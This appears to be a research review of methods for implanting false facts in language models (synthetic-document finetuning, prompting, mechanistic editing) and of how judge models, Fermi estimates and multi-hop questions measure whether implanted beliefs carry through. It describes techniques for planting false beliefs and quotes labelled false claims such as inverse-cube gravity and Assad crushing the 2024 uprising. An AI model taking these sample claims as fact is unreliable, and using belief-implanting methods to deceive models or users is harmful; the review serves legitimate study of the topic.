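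In another example, the false fact is that a space telescope has found an Earth-like planet with oceans orbiting the star Proxima Centauri. The question asks how long a spacecraft at 20% of the speed of light would take to reach "the newly identified planet", so it states the claim that the model is supposed to supply. The answer also doesn't depend on the claim. The star is about 4.25 light-years away, so the trip takes 4.25 ÷ 0.2, or about 21 years, whether or not the planet exists.

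The last of the three examples is better because the model has to supply a date that affects the answer. The false fact is that the Hubble Space Telescope launched in 1992, when it actually launched in 1990. The question asks how many shuttle missions flew between the Challenger disaster in 1986 and Hubble's launch. The model answers that there were none, which is wrong for either launch date because shuttle flights resumed in 1988. The response still counts as reflecting the false fact because it mentions a launch in 1992.

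Three examples can't show how common such faults are among the 200 questions, but they were drawn at random from the accepted responses, so the faults are probably not rare. Slocum and colleagues evidently had some trouble with premises too, since they warn their Fermi judge that a model can work with a phrase such as "rapid temperature transfer procedures" without believing that bakers really use such procedures.

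### How reliable are judge models?

Sutradhar and Roger checked a sample of the judge's output by hand, but neither they nor Slocum and colleagues report how often the judge agreed with a person. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on judge models in other tasks suggests that agreement varies too much to assume it was high here.

Judge models can do well when the rules are clear. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of honest research, had three people label 997 responses using the same rules as the judges. Each pair of people agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of the responses. Two judge models agreed on 96.3% of about 20,500 responses. The higher agreement doesn't show that the judges are more accurate than people, because two judges can share the same mistakes. Agreement was lowest for covert prompts, both among people and between people and judges. Estimation probes are also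 indirect, so they may be harder to judge than most tasks.

A judge can agree with people on most answers and still make errors that nearly all go in one direction. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge marking answers to legal questions agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that people rejected in only 0.9%. As a result, it marked only about 62% of the answers correct, while people marked 72% correct. Some of the answers it wrongly rejected were, like many estimates, consistent with the facts but short on detail.

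*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct for such errors. Researchers first label some responses by hand to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity. For an estimation probe, sensitivity would be the share of false-version responses that the judge labels as false-version, and specificity the share of all other responses that it labels as not false-version. If *p* is the share of responses that the judge labels as false-version, the corrected rate is as follows.

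(*p* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

One of the paper's examples is a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Suppose a model relies on the false fact in 20 of every 100 responses. The judge would correctly flag 18 of those 20 and wrongly flag 24 of the other 80, giving a measured rate of 42%. The formula corrects this to (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6, or 20%. If the model never relied on the false fact, the measured rate would still be 30%. Such errors therefore distort the measured rate most when the true rate is low, as it should be for most facts in an unmodified model.

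*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that researchers who compare two models shouldn't assume that the same correction fits both. A finetuned model may write confidently about professional baking standards while an unmodified model writes in general terms, and a judge could easily make different mistakes on the two. The hand-labelled sample should therefore include enough responses from each model to check whether the judge's errors differ.

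A judge model's instructions can also work less well on new examples than on those used to develop them. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) tested this with models that judged how faithfully a text follows its source data. The researchers tuned the instructions on 540 hand-labelled examples, with DeepSeek as the judge, and then tried them on 108 new ones. DeepSeek's agreement with people fell from 0.56 to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another model, Kimi, stayed at 0.71 with the same instructions.

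The Fermi instructions of Slocum and colleagues seem to have had similar tuning, since they label the rule about silence an "important change" and list warning signs of overconfident marking. All the worked examples are about baking, so the judge may apply the instructions less well to responses about gravity or a vote in Kansas. Checking this would require hand-labelled responses about those facts.

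Judges do worse when assessing an overall impression. *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how easily models accept misinformation, used a judge to decide which texts seemed trustworthy, and two people rated 180 of the same texts. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected text, the people's ratings favoured the accepted text about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A judge of estimates can easily check whether a response contains "450°F", but deciding whether the response treats that figure as established fact is closer to assessing an impression.

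People may disagree about such cases too. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), five people labelled 30 responses for historical revisionism and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.56 on a scale that corrects for chance. The judges' majority verdict agreed more closely with the people's majority verdict, at 0.72, which the paper presents as evidence that the judges are at least as consistent as people. This comparison somewhat favours the judges, because taking a majority removes much of the disagreement between individuals. The figures are also rough, since they come from only 30 responses.

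### What a study should report

Readers can check an implanted-fact rate only if the researchers publish how many of each model's responses were labeled false-version, true-version and ambiguous. With these counts, readers can calculate the rate with and without the ambiguous responses, and see whether a rate of 75% comes from 40 responses or eight. Separate counts for each question are the most useful, because they show which questions never produce a true-version label.

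Researchers should also have at least two people label a sample of the responses without knowing which model wrote them, and report how often the people agreed with each other and with the judge. The sample needs to cover several facts and every model in the comparison. It should include responses the judge called ambiguous, since so many fall into that category under the Fermi rule. The error bars in Slocum and colleagues' plots show how much the rate varies from fact to fact, not how often the judge was wrong.

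The same judge also needs to score the unmodified model's answers to the same questions. Slocum and colleagues do this, and it matters most for events after the knowledge cutoff. The true events they chose were newsworthy and tended to be surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the unmodified model often sided with the false version. For a question like the one on tuition, the unmodified model might give only ambiguous responses, in which case the baseline would be zero if the study counts them and undefined if it excludes them.

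## Do implanted facts show up in a model's estimates?

Implanted facts often show up in a model's estimates, depending on how researchers implant them. Slocum and colleagues found that a model would use false facts in Fermi estimates after finetuning or prompting, but mostly not after mechanistic editing. Sutradhar and Roger then trained one model to use any fact in its prompt. For most kinds of fact, its estimates relied on the false version nearly as often as those of models trained on each fact separately. But the results vary with the kind of fact, and a high rate of estimates that rely on the false version doesn't always mean that the implanting worked.

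### The experiment with 24 facts

For each of 24 false facts, Slocum and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct: the unmodified model, one with a persuasive system prompt, one edited with AlphaEdit, and one finetuned on synthetic documents. Nine of the facts were classed as egregious, and the other three classes had five each.

They implanted one fact at a time, so the finetuned results come from 24 separate models. They trained each one on about 20 million tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with ordinary web pages. The training left the original weights unchanged and adjusted a much smaller set of added weights. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact.

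The researchers gave every version the same practical tasks, questions about consequences, and Fermi estimates. In the practical tasks, the finetuned and prompted versions both used the implanted facts at high rates, except for the egregious ones. This is more impressive for the finetuned version because its training text, such as news articles and textbook pages, was unlike the tasks, which asked for working code or web pages and listed tools and requirements. Both versions also used the facts in their answers about consequences and in their estimates. The edited version did badly on all three tests.

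In one test, the false fact was that traders unconsciously follow Fibonacci ratios. A question about its consequences came from an imaginary committee redesigning a master's degree in finance, which asked whether to require courses in psychology and neuroscience. The finetuned and prompted versions both recommended the courses and cited the made-up effect. They gave the same five supporting points in the same order, with much of the same wording. The edited version gave arguments for and against requiring the courses and didn't mention Fibonacci.

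The prompted version had the false claim in its prompt and the finetuned version did not, but nobody could tell this from the two answers. The tests of use therefore distinguish mechanistic editing from prompting and finetuning, but they don't distinguish prompting from finetuning. Slocum and colleagues found a clear difference between those two only when they challenged the models. We can't conclude that a false fact has become part of what a model knows just because the model uses it in its estimates.

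Models might use a fact less often in estimates than in practical tasks, since an estimate is usually further from the fact, but the experiment doesn't settle this. One reason is that the judge treats silence differently in different tests. Another is that some of the practical tasks give strong hints. In one, the model has to fix a trading program and is told that retail traders seem to cluster their orders around "certain percentage-based retracement levels", which is most of the false claim. Comparing the four versions within one test is therefore safer than comparing one version across tests.

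### High rates without any implanting

For events after the knowledge cutoff, the unmodified model already scored high, because the real events were surprising and often did not happen in the false versions. In one false version, the Syrian government crushed the December 2024 uprising that in reality overthrew it.

Suppose a model whose training data ends before Assad fell in December 2024 is asked to estimate what the Syrian state will spend on its army in 2025. It will probably assume that Assad is still in power, because in everything it read he was, and his government had survived more than a decade of civil war. A judge could well label this as the false version, although nobody has implanted anything and the model is only out of date.

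The rate for these facts is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline. Suppose the unmodified model's estimates fit the false version 70% of the time and the finetuned model's fit it 90% of the time. Finetuning has then added at most 20 percentage points. For an egregious fact, the baseline should be close to zero, so nearly the whole rate is the effect of implanting.

Plausibility matters within the other classes too. Slocum and colleagues measured it in two ways before they implanted any facts. First, they had the unmodified model rate each false claim from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true). These ratings predicted fairly weakly how well finetuning would work. Then they gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. This probability was a much better predictor, with an r² near 0.6 on most of their measures, which means it accounted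 for roughly 60% of the variation in success between facts.

### Gravity and exoplanets

Slocum and colleagues report that implanting the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law sometimes changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets, which are planets around other stars. Of the effects they report, this one is the furthest removed from the implanted claim. A model has to work out what the false law would do to orbits before it can use the law in this estimate.

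It could do this in at least two ways. One is to consider how long planets take to orbit their star. This time grows with the distance from the star to the power of 1.5 under the real law, but would grow with the square of the distance under an inverse cube law. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth, so if we keep the Earth's year the same, the two laws give these figures.

Real law: 5.2^1.5 ≈ 12 years

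Inverse cube law: 5.2² ≈ 27 years

Astronomers find many exoplanets by watching a star dim as a planet crosses in front of it. A survey lasting a few years is less likely to catch a planet that takes 27 years to orbit than one that takes 12. But if the implanted fact were true, planets closer to their star than the Earth is to the Sun would orbit faster than they really do and be easier to find. A model that reasoned this way could raise or lower its estimate.

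The other way is to ask whether planets would stay in orbit at all. Under an inverse cube law, a small nudge would send a planet in a circular orbit spiralling into its star or drifting away for good. A model that took this into account should estimate that there are hardly any exoplanets to find.

Slocum and colleagues print full transcripts of the tests of use only for Fibonacci trading, so readers can't see which of these routes the model took, if either. It may have stated the cube law and then used an ordinary figure for how common planets are. The example shows that the false law can come up when the model is asked to estimate something else, even though the law belongs to the class of claims hardest to implant. It is weaker evidence that the model worked out what the law implies.

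### Why mechanistic editing fails

AlphaEdit ties the new value, such as "450°F", to the model's internal state at the last token of the subject, such as "the best temperature for baking a cake". But that state also carries information about everything earlier in the sentence, so if the subject is long, or other words come between the subject and the object, the edit attaches the new value to a mixture of all of them. Slocum and colleagues got their best results with subjects and objects of as few tokens as possible, placed close together, but claims that short often left out the context that made the story coherent. Giving the method many different wordings of each claim did not consistently improve the results.

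Estimates probably make this harder. A question about bakery maintenance doesn't contain the phrase the edit is tied to, and the model may never write anything close to that phrase while working out the budget. If it doesn't, nothing would prompt it to use the new value.

Little of the story survived in the edited version's response to the trading task, for example. The response designed an alert system instead of fixing the program. It included Fibonacci levels, but these are a real tool that many traders use deliberately. Two of the listed levels, 50% and 78.6%, are standard in that kind of analysis and don't appear in the false description. The response contained nothing about the invented research or about traders following the ratios unconsciously, and Slocum and colleagues mark it as not using the implanted fact.

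In their summary of the paper, Slocum and colleagues conclude that mechanistic editing "largely fails" to make facts carry over to indirectly related subjects. Editing did poorly across all their tests, so this result is better evidence about the method than about estimation. For the same reason, the edited models are not a clear case of a model that can state a false fact but doesn't reason with it. Finding such a case would require an edit that works reliably on direct questions but fails on estimates.

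### One model for any fact

Slocum and colleagues added a system prompt to their finetuned models, but it didn't reliably help, and for egregious facts it made the results considerably worse. Sutradhar and Roger combined finetuning and prompting differently, by training one model to use whatever fact appears in a tag in its prompt.

They started with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their method has four steps.

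1. Language models write several hundred synthetic documents for each false fact. Some state the fact outright, while others mention it in passing or take it for granted.
2. Each training example begins with a system prompt that gives the fact inside a tag, followed by one of the documents. The model learns to predict the document but not the prompt.
3. The researchers mix in documents about true facts, so that the tag doesn't become a sign that the contents are false. They also add ordinary questions with no fact in the tag, or with an irrelevant one, paired with the original model's answers. These teach the model to leave a fact out when it has no bearing on the question.
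4. For the test, they put a new fact in the tag and talk to the model as they would to any chatbot.

The main version trained on about 497,000 documents covering 1,025 facts. The researchers tested it on 25 facts that were not in its training data. For comparison, they finetuned a separate model for each of those facts in the usual way, using 10,000 documents per fact.

| | Slocum and colleagues | Sutradhar and Roger |
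|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
| Finetuning | One model per fact | One model for all facts |
| Documents about the tested fact | 40,000 | None |
| Where the finetuned model gets the fact | Its weights | Its prompt |
| Response that uses the fact but cites the prompt | Can count as a success | Counts as a failure |

On Fermi estimates and questions about consequences, the single model used the false fact nearly as often as the separately trained models did. This held for egregious falsehoods, subtle ones and events before the cutoff. On practical tasks it did worse because it cited the prompt much more often. Sutradhar and Roger then added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without naming the prompt as its source. This made the model cite the prompt less, but it still did worse than the separately trained models on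 practical tasks.

Putting the fact in the prompt may produce better results on these Fermi questions than it would on harder ones. Some of the study's questions, such as the earlier one about the altitude of Canada's capital, take only a step or two to answer once the model has the fact.

### Why events after the cutoff are the exception

For events after the cutoff, the single model did worse than the separately trained ones on every test. Sutradhar and Roger think this is because the model has no earlier information about these events, so it treats the implanted fact as coming from the prompt. A false detail about the discovery of the Higgs boson can blend in with what the model has already learned about the subject, but for an event in 2026 the prompt is its only source of information.

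The false events in this study also differ from those that Slocum and colleagues used. This study's events include Tom Hanks retiring from acting to run a pottery business in Maine and Jupiter's Great Red Spot disappearing after centuries of observation. These claims would surprise almost anyone, and no model would assume them by default, though a model might well assume that the Syrian government was still in place. Both studies use the same name for this class of events, but Slocum and colleagues' version includes claims that the unmodified model already found likely.

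The studies also seem to disagree about prompting. Slocum and colleagues found that it worked well on tests of use, while Sutradhar and Roger gave their original model the fact in its prompt and recorded a rate near zero on all three. Scoring explains at least part of this difference. The original Qwen model sometimes went along with the fact, but it almost always said where the fact came from, which Sutradhar and Roger counted as a failure. The prompts were also very different, since Slocum and colleagues used the most effective of their 20 persuasive prompts and Sutradhar and Roger used a bare statement in a tag.

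### More training facts

Sutradhar and Roger also varied the number of training facts, using 100 documents per fact. They measured the effect by asking simple questions about the fact in the prompt, again using facts the model had not seen in training. The rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

They describe the growth as roughly log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in facts adds about the same amount. The first 100 facts added 0.56. Going from 100 to 10,000 facts added 0.21, or about 0.1 for each tenfold increase. So most of the improvement came early, perhaps because the model first had to learn what the tag was for.

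Since every extra fact brought 100 more documents, the improvement could have come from the amount of text. Another experiment makes this less likely. The researchers trained models on 40 facts and varied the number of documents for each. The rate rose from 0.44 with one document per fact to 0.56 with 100, but only to 0.57 with 500. Training on the tag with many different facts seems to help more than adding documents about the same ones.

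These figures come from direct questions, so they don't show that the use of facts in estimates grows in the same way. A model could get better at repeating the tag's contents without getting better at reasoning from them. The rates are also lower for facts from other sources. Sutradhar and Roger took 50 false claims from two public datasets, including the claim that Kuching, a city in Malaysia, is a province of Taiwan. If we count only answers that don't cite the prompt, the rate for these claims rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000. For the researchers' own claims, it rose from about 0.54 to 0.76 over the same range.

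The researchers tested the main version on the outside claims with four tests, one of which was Fermi estimates. Across the four, the model used these claims without citing the prompt about 55% of the time, compared with about 78% for the researchers' own claims. Reinforcement learning closed most of the gap. Before that stage, the rate also fell from 77% to about 40% when the researchers replaced the one-sentence fact with a news article or a policy document.

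### How far the results reach

Both studies measured estimates in fairly small models. Sutradhar and Roger repeated their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B and got similar results. Slocum and colleagues developed their finetuning method on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model they report results for, so the method may suit that model better than others.

It isn't clear what would happen with larger models. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in models of 1 to 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones took them up at least as well, but they measured this with direct questions. Sutradhar and Roger tried their method on Qwen3.6-27B, with less encouraging results. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, the model went along with the fact in about 90% of its answers to simple questions, but never more than 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. They suggest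 that more capable models might be harder to convince because they have firmer prior knowledge and are better at noticing a conflict with it.

Other researchers who implant facts don't always use estimates. *Shallow Beliefs* reused many of Slocum and colleagues' tests, but it relied on practical tasks and questions about consequences to test whether a model uses a fact in related contexts. A post on the Alignment Forum, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, replicates some earlier results on synthetic document finetuning and argues that measurement is the main problem in this area. It holds that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that a researcher could simply check. If so, how often an implanted fact shows up in Fermi estimates measures one of those tendencies, and we have no reason to expect the others to match it.

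The researchers also chose the facts themselves, and used only a few. With five facts in a class, one fact that always appears in estimates instead of never appearing raises the class average by 20 percentage points. Sutradhar and Roger tested 25 facts, which raises the same problem. If they divided the facts evenly among the four classes, each class has about six facts and 50 questions, and the eight questions about one fact are likely to succeed or fail together. A small difference between two classes could therefore be due to which facts the researchers happened to pick.

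## Does a changed fact carry through several steps of reasoning?

After finetuning, a changed fact usually carries through several steps of reasoning if the model can write the steps out, but often doesn't if the model has to answer immediately. Most of the evidence comes from multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts. Unlike a Fermi estimate, a multi-hop question has one correct answer before the change and another after it, so a simple program can grade the answers.

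### Facts as links in a chain

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) represents a fact as a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). A multi-hop question follows a chain of triples in which the object of each triple is the subject of the next.

(s₁, r₁, o₁) → (s₂, r₂, o₂) → … → (sₙ, rₙ, oₙ), where s₂ = o₁, s₃ = o₂ and so on

A multi-step question contains the first subject and the relations, and its answer is the last object. For example, "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" has two links, one from the United Kingdom to Boris Johnson and one from him to Carrie Johnson. Boris Johnson is the bridge between the links, but his name isn't in the question.

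Suppose researchers edit the first link so that the Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak. The second link now has to start from Sunak, so the answer changes to Akshata Murty. The edit doesn't mention her, so the model has to combine the new fact with one it had already learned. Similarly, a model with the false cake temperature has to combine that temperature with what it has learned about oven wear. The bakery budget follows less strictly from the changed fact, though, because the model has to estimate how much sooner an oven wears out at 450°F.

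### The first tests

Zhong and colleagues built chains of two to four linked facts from Wikidata, a public database. They kept only chains whose facts GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could recall individually. After editing one to four facts in each chain, they asked about the end of the chain in three wordings. They counted the model as correct if it answered any wording correctly.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions correct | Correct with written reasoning |
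|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | n/a | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Finetuning one layer | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

ROME and MEMIT are mechanistic editing methods, and MEND uses a second network to calculate the change in weights. The model edited with MEMIT could state nearly every new fact, but it answered only 7% of the questions that depended on them. Having the model write out its reasoning didn't help much, so this doesn't solve the problem if the model fails to produce the new fact at the step where it needs it.

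GPT-J could reason with new facts that it received as text. Zhong and colleagues also tried keeping the edited facts in a list outside the model. The model split each question into smaller ones, answered them in turn, and checked each answer against the closest fact on the list. When the list held the edits for only one question at a time, GPT-J answered 38.9% of the questions correctly, about the same share as before any editing.

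A few months later, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits and six kinds of test. One edit gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Kind of consequence | What the researchers check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow by logic change too | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince |
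| Compositionality I | The model can go on from the new object to facts about it | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The model can reach the edited fact from another subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Subject aliasing | The edit holds under another name | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too |
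| Preservation | Other correct answers survive | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
| Relation specificity | Unrelated facts about the subject stay the same | Prince's mother is the same person |

Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only on test questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. Even so, methods that change the model's weights averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. Nearly all edits still held when a question used another name for the subject, but few carried through to their logical consequences when the subject was famous. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a famous subject has many more related facts to update. The best results came from leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact.

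A model that fails to use an implanted fact hasn't necessarily gone back to the true one, which matters for scoring estimates. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures of a LLaMA model edited with ROME. The model gave the original answer in only 20.5% of them, something like "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest.

Edits can also change too much. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied five editing methods to GPT-J and tested the results on RippleEdits. On average, the edits changed 63% of the facts that should have changed, but also 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same. An estimation probe therefore needs control questions whose answers should not change. If a model with the false cake temperature raises its estimates of both a bakery's maintenance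 budget and its rent, the higher maintenance budget is weak evidence that the model is reasoning about heat.

### Answers that the edit gives away

Some of the questions in RippleEdits are easier than they look. For example, one asks for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records. The edit itself contains the answer, Nicholas Carminowe, so a model could get this right by repeating the name.

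Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, found that 31.9% of the answers in their RippleEdits test set appeared word for word in the edited fact. They scored the questions with these answers separately from the rest, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Training the model on the edited fact raised its score on these questions from 11.6 to 76.0, but its score on the rest fell from 9.2 to 7.8.

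A single average would have hidden this. The combined score is about 39 across the questions whose answers the edit should affect, of which 1,373 had a copyable answer and 1,586 did not.

(1,373 × 76.0 + 1,586 × 7.8) ÷ 2,959 ≈ 39

The same calculation for the untrained model gives about 10, so training would seem to have nearly quadrupled the model's ability to reason with new facts, even though all of the gain came from answers it could copy. Earlier RippleEdits averages that pool copyable answers with the rest may therefore overstate how well facts carry through. The problem is probably worst for methods that resemble ordinary training, since MEMIT scored no more than 22.5 even on the copyable answers.

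Liu and colleagues propose a method, also called PropMEND, in which a second network trains on thousands of other edits and their consequences and learns to adjust the weight changes that ordinary training would make. This raised the score on answers that the model couldn't copy to 22.4, the same as putting the fact in the prompt. On a second set of questions, about well-known entities, accuracy was 64.0% for the kinds of fact the second network had trained on, but 17.7% in the hardest test with unfamiliar ones. The second network had apparently learned more about particular relations than about how to make any fact carry through.

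Estimation probes have a similar problem, because the details that a judge counts as evidence, such as 450°F, appear many times in the documents used to finetune the model. A response that works out a consequence those documents never mention would be better evidence of reasoning.

### The two-hop curse

Researchers can't easily tell whether a model combined two real facts or had already seen the answer in its training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. In one of their 693 invented chains, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the separate facts in 30 wordings. To teach the models to combine facts, they also trained them on questions that required both facts for 450 of the chains, then tested them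 on the other 243.

The models could recall each fact separately, and they could usually say where Russ's spouse was born if they first wrote that Russ was married to Hay. But when they had to name the city immediately, they did no better than chance. The paper's original title called this failure the two-hop curse.

The model may have failed to combine the two facts because it looked them up in the wrong order. A model processes text through a series of layers, so it can only combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step if it looks up the first in an earlier layer than the second. Balesni and colleagues forced this order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, but it didn't help. An extra training signal that rewarded the model for working out the intermediate step internally didn't help either.

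The curse was weaker in two other settings. Models had some success without written reasoning when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also did better when one of the facts was real. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, a model could sometimes say immediately who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, accuracy was about 20%, although the models recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones.

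Testing an implanted fact with an estimation probe is closest to this last case, because the model combines one new fact with ordinary knowledge. But synthetic documents may also state the fact and its consequences together. If a document about the cake claim mentions that hotter ovens wear out sooner, a model can repeat the connection without inferring it. Researchers could check for this by searching the training documents for the consequence they plan to ask about.

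### Editing the last link or an earlier one

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) argues that finetuned models can still reason with a new fact, but that training stores it in the wrong form. The argument depends on which link in the chain of reasoning the researchers edit. If they edit the last link, the answer is the new object, which training has taught the model to produce. If they edit an earlier link, the new object is only an intermediate step towards a different answer, which the model already knew.

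For example, one edit makes the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia. To name her country of citizenship, the model only has to repeat the edit, but to name that country's official language, it has to infer Latvian, which the edit doesn't mention. When asked for the language, the finetuned model answered "Latvia".

Shi tested three models on 213 MQuAKE questions with an edited first link and an unedited second one. After ordinary finetuning, each model answered about 30% of them correctly without written reasoning, although it recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts. When the edited link was the last one, models finetuned the same way scored between 81% and 89%.

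To find out why, Shi looked at the model's internal state at the end of the bridge phrase, "the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship". The second link uses this state from the middle layers onwards. After ordinary finetuning, the state was no closer to the model's usual state for the new country than it had been before the edit. Shi then replaced only this state with the one the original model has when it reads the new country's name. On a fill-in-the-blank form of the questions, this raised the accuracy of finetuned Qwen2.5-7B models from 0.21–0.28 to about 0.55, so the second link still worked once it had the right input.

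Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to produce that state for itself.

1. Train the model on the new fact and six paraphrases, as in ordinary finetuning.
2. Record the original model's internal state at the word "Latvia" in a neutral sentence, "This is about Latvia".
3. Penalise the model if its state at the end of "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" differs from the recorded one.
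4. Penalise it if the same phrase about three other people no longer produces its original state.

The penalty in step 3 is the squared distance between *h*, the state at the end of the phrase, and *e*, the recorded state in the same layer, relative to the size of *e*.

L_read = ‖h − e‖² ÷ ‖e‖²

The full training objective adds this and the penalty from step 4, L_keep, to the ordinary training loss.

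L = L_ordinary + 3 × (L_read + L_keep)

| Accuracy on the 213 questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, before any edit | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Finetuning with added reasoning examples | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| LEGIBLE | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

With LEGIBLE, the models combined new facts more often than they had combined the original ones. The method also raised Llama's accuracy on the benchmark of Balesni and colleagues from 0.17 to 0.49. Shi thought the highest possible score there was 0.67, which the model got when the question named the bridge outright. The program that marked the 213 questions was lenient, accepting the right answer anywhere in the response to either of two wordings of the question. Under stricter marking, both methods scored lower, but LEGIBLE stayed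 ahead, with 0.45 to 0.53 against 0.11 to 0.21 for ordinary finetuning.

LEGIBLE still damages other knowledge. On Qwen2.5-7B it preserved 66% of the facts the model had known about other subjects of the same relation, while ordinary finetuning preserved 42%. LEGIBLE also needs a short phrase referring to the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of". It is less obvious how to write one for a claim that takes several paragraphs to explain, like the one about traders and Fibonacci ratios.

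AlphaEdit does surprisingly well in the table, given that mechanistic editing mostly failed on Fermi estimates. But all 213 questions name the subject of the edit, which an estimate like the bakery budget doesn't. When Shi edited only the second link, whose subject the question doesn't name, AlphaEdit scored between 0.06 and 0.12. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, found a similar pattern with ROME and MEMIT on LLaMA2-7B. The edits succeeded 98% to 99% of the time, but accuracy was 0.18 to 0.20 when the model had to go from the new object to another fact, and 0.03 to 0.04 when it had to reach the edited fact through another subject.

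Other papers explain the two-hop curse differently. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models join facts reliably only when the second link resembles the joined examples they were trained on. When they fail, the lower layers still represent the bridge correctly, but the upper layers have learned to turn it straight into an answer instead of reasoning from it. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) proposes adding training examples that map each bridge to itself, and reports that this makes joining reliable in synthetic settings. The accounts differ on where the process fails, but all of them attribute the failure to how the model stores or handles the bridge. A wrong answer to a multi-hop question is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't take the new fact to be true.

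### How many links can a model join silently?

Models have trouble combining even unedited facts when they can't write out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Ryan Greenblatt, January 2026) tested strong models on facts they already knew. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age when he died (86, so the answer is radon). Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

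*ImplicitHop* (2026) reports similar limits for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their reasoning mode turned off. They answered 37% to 64% of two-link questions from memory, but no more than 12% of questions with four or more links, although they could recall each fact on its own. When the prompt contained the facts, with invented names and 16 irrelevant chains mixed in, all three models got at least 94% right for up to three links. The main difficulty seems to be using one remembered fact to retrieve another.

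How often models join facts also depends on the kind of bridge. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, the best models joined facts 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. This is discouraging for estimation tasks, because most of their intermediate steps are numbers. Tesla's age is also a numerical bridge, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

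Larger models might eventually connect longer chains of facts, but the training required seems to grow quickly. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch and found that the data needed grew exponentially with the number of links, while the number of layers needed grew only linearly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes much larger training runs, on a trillion tokens of general text. Only the largest models, with 8 billion weights, reached about 50% accuracy on two-link questions about birth years, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text preceded the question.

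### From consequences back to the fact

Models can also infer a fact from its consequences. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues finetuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". One training example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but this was not in any training document, and the researchers left out every known city within 2,000 km of it.

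When asked directly, without writing out any reasoning, the finetuned models named the right city 56% of the time. On multiple-choice questions about what people eat there, they gave the correct food an average probability of 57%, even though the other options came from neighbouring countries. The food question requires one more step, from the hidden city to its country's cooking.

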